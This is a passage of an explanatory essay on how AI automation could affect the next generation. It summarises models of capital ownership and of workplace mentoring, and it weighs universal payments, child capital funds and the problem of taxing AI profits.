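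Automation's effect on households depends on ownership as well as wages. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two scenarios in a model where households differ in skill and wealth. In the pessimistic scenario, automation replaces much low-skilled work, makes it harder to move into skilled work, makes existing equipment obsolete and benefits relatively few owners. Households consume less than they would have without automation, and the economy has less capital. In the optimistic scenario, with larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, both consumption and capital rise.

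Bayraktar describes the pessimistic scenario as a stress test, not a forecast. Using American data on AI adoption, pay and share ownership, he places the current economy near the boundary between the two scenarios. Because the scenarios differ in several ways, comparing them doesn't show how much broader ownership would achieve on its own. The model also has no separate generations, so any conclusion about children is an inference. Shares in companies that profit from AI can provide money for children when their parents lose wages, but families that own nothing don't have this source of money.

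### When beginners learn from weaker experts

Automation can also harm the next generation through the workplace. Many skills are hard to write down, and beginners learn them by working beside someone experienced. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models what happens when machines take over some of the beginners' work. In the model, output rises at once, but later growth can slow even if just as many beginners have jobs.

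In Ide's model, each beginner works for one expert and later becomes as skilled as that expert. Suppose there are 12 beginners and three experts, with skill levels of 10, 8 and 6, and each expert needs six beginners. Only the best two experts can hire, and the next generation has an average skill of 9. If machines then do a third of the beginners' tasks, each expert needs only four beginners, so the weakest expert can hire too. All 12 beginners still have jobs, and output rises because three experts are working instead of two. But four of the beginners now learn from the weakest expert, so the next generation's average skill falls from 9 to 8.

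In the model, beginners can't pay for places with the best experts, even though their higher later earnings could make paying worthwhile. They start with no money and can't borrow against skills that no lender could repossess. The most they can do is work for nothing, and automation makes their work less valuable to the expert. Experts therefore have too little reason to keep training beginners, and the total income of present and future generations can fall.

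AI can also raise the average skill of the next generation. If it saves the best expert so much time that she can run two projects, she takes on eight beginners and the second-best expert takes the other four, which raises the average to about 9.3. New kinds of work for beginners would also help, because the best experts would hire more beginners.

Ide thinks the early effects of generative AI look more like the harmful case, since young workers in exposed occupations have done worse than older ones. But hiring figures don't record whom young people learn from. The evidence that graduates are moving to less prestigious firms is still anecdotal, and there is little direct evidence that new technology changes who trains beginners.

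This problem could affect children whose parents never lose a job, so studies of parental layoffs would not capture it. It could also make family wealth more important. All beginners in the model are equally poor, but some real parents can support a grown child through a badly paid position with an excellent mentor, and displaced parents are less likely to be able to do so. If good positions become scarcer, children of displaced parents might lose more of them than other children do, though no study has tested this.

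The loss of workplace learning matters most when automation is partial and experienced people are still needed. If AI could also do the experts' work, a shortage of human experts would reduce output less. The more basic problem for young people would then be that neither beginners nor experts could count on a good wage.

### If wages no longer set living standards

Under partial automation, most families still live mainly on wages, so a parent's lost pay is a reasonable measure of what a child stands to lose, and retraining or more schooling can still help. Advanced AI might make wages a small part of most families' income. Children's living standards would then depend mainly on what their families owned and what the government paid them. Even then, wages might not disappear, since some people may prefer human teachers or nurses, and the tasks that AI can't do might pay well.

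The estimates from past layoffs would then be of little use. A loss of $2,500 a year in wages, which is serious for someone who depends on them, would be trivial for someone who lives on dividends. Inheritance could replace the job market as the main source of inequality. An inheritance of $1 million earning 5 percent provides $50,000 a year without work, and a child who inherits nothing would lack that income however well they did at school.

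One response is to tax the profits from AI and pay everyone a regular sum. Paying $10,000 a year for each of the roughly 70 million children in the United States would cost $700 billion, or a little over 2 percent of a $30 trillion economy. That would be an enormous program today, but far easier to afford if AI greatly increased output.

Another response is to share capital, by giving each child a stake in companies or in a public fund that owns them. At a return of 4 percent, it takes $250,000 to provide $10,000 a year, or $17.5 trillion for 70 million children. Small savings accounts for newborns would provide far less. A deposit of $5,000 that grows by 5 percent a year is worth about $12,000 after 18 years, enough to pay out roughly $480 a year. Even if AI raised the return to 10 percent, the account would reach only about $28,000. To replace wages, a government would have to put a substantial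 part of the economy into the fund, by buying shares or requiring companies to contribute them.

The usual argument for sharing capital is that income payments depend on politics. A government can cut them in any budget, as Israel did with its child benefits, and people whose work nobody needs may have little power to object. Owning a share of a fund gives people a legal claim to the money, which makes the income harder to take away, but a government can still tax the fund or change its rules. A displaced parent with a mortgage to pay might also reasonably sell a child's shares, leaving the child with nothing later. A trust that pays out only when the child is grown would prevent this, but it would also keep the money from a family that needs it now.

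Critics of both proposals argue that people would work less. That is a real loss while the economy depends on human work, but even then it has to be weighed against the gains for children. In Brazil and Israel, benefits led some displaced parents to work less but still seem to have helped their children. If AI did most of the work, the country would lose much less output when a parent stayed at home, so the objection weakens as AI becomes more capable.

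Taxing profits may be hard, because companies can move them abroad. A small country that buys its AI services from foreign companies might have few profits to tax. It could instead build a fund that owns shares in companies around the world, but it would need to buy the shares before their prices reflected most of the gains from AI. A country that waited until wages had fallen would have to pay more for the shares while collecting less tax. This is a strong reason to start early, but starting early means investing public money before anyone knows whether AI will be as profitable as investors expect.

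Money may also not replace everything a job provides. Ananat and colleagues found that job losses in a state reduced college attendance by about the same amount whether its colleges were cheap or expensive, and Ananat concluded that affordability was not the main reason job losses increase inequality. If children give up on college because they see no future in their area, a regular payment to their parents may not change their minds. It is also unclear what would motivate teenagers to study if schooling no longer raised pay.

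The Cherokee casino payments, which seem to have kept the poorest children in school longer, are the closest real example of sharing capital among families. But tribe members lived in an economy where education still led to better jobs. A national fund could copy the tribe's rule of paying teenagers sooner if they finished high school, but it couldn't guarantee that a diploma would help them get a job.

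The Cherokee results are also hard to scale up, for much the same reason as the layoff estimates. A few thousand families with extra money can move to a better neighborhood without affecting house prices. If every family received the same payment, many would compete for the same homes near good schools, and part of the money would go to the sellers. Food, clothing and other goods that AI could help produce more cheaply wouldn't have this problem. A universal payment might therefore do more to end material hardship than to give poor children the same opportunities as rich ones.
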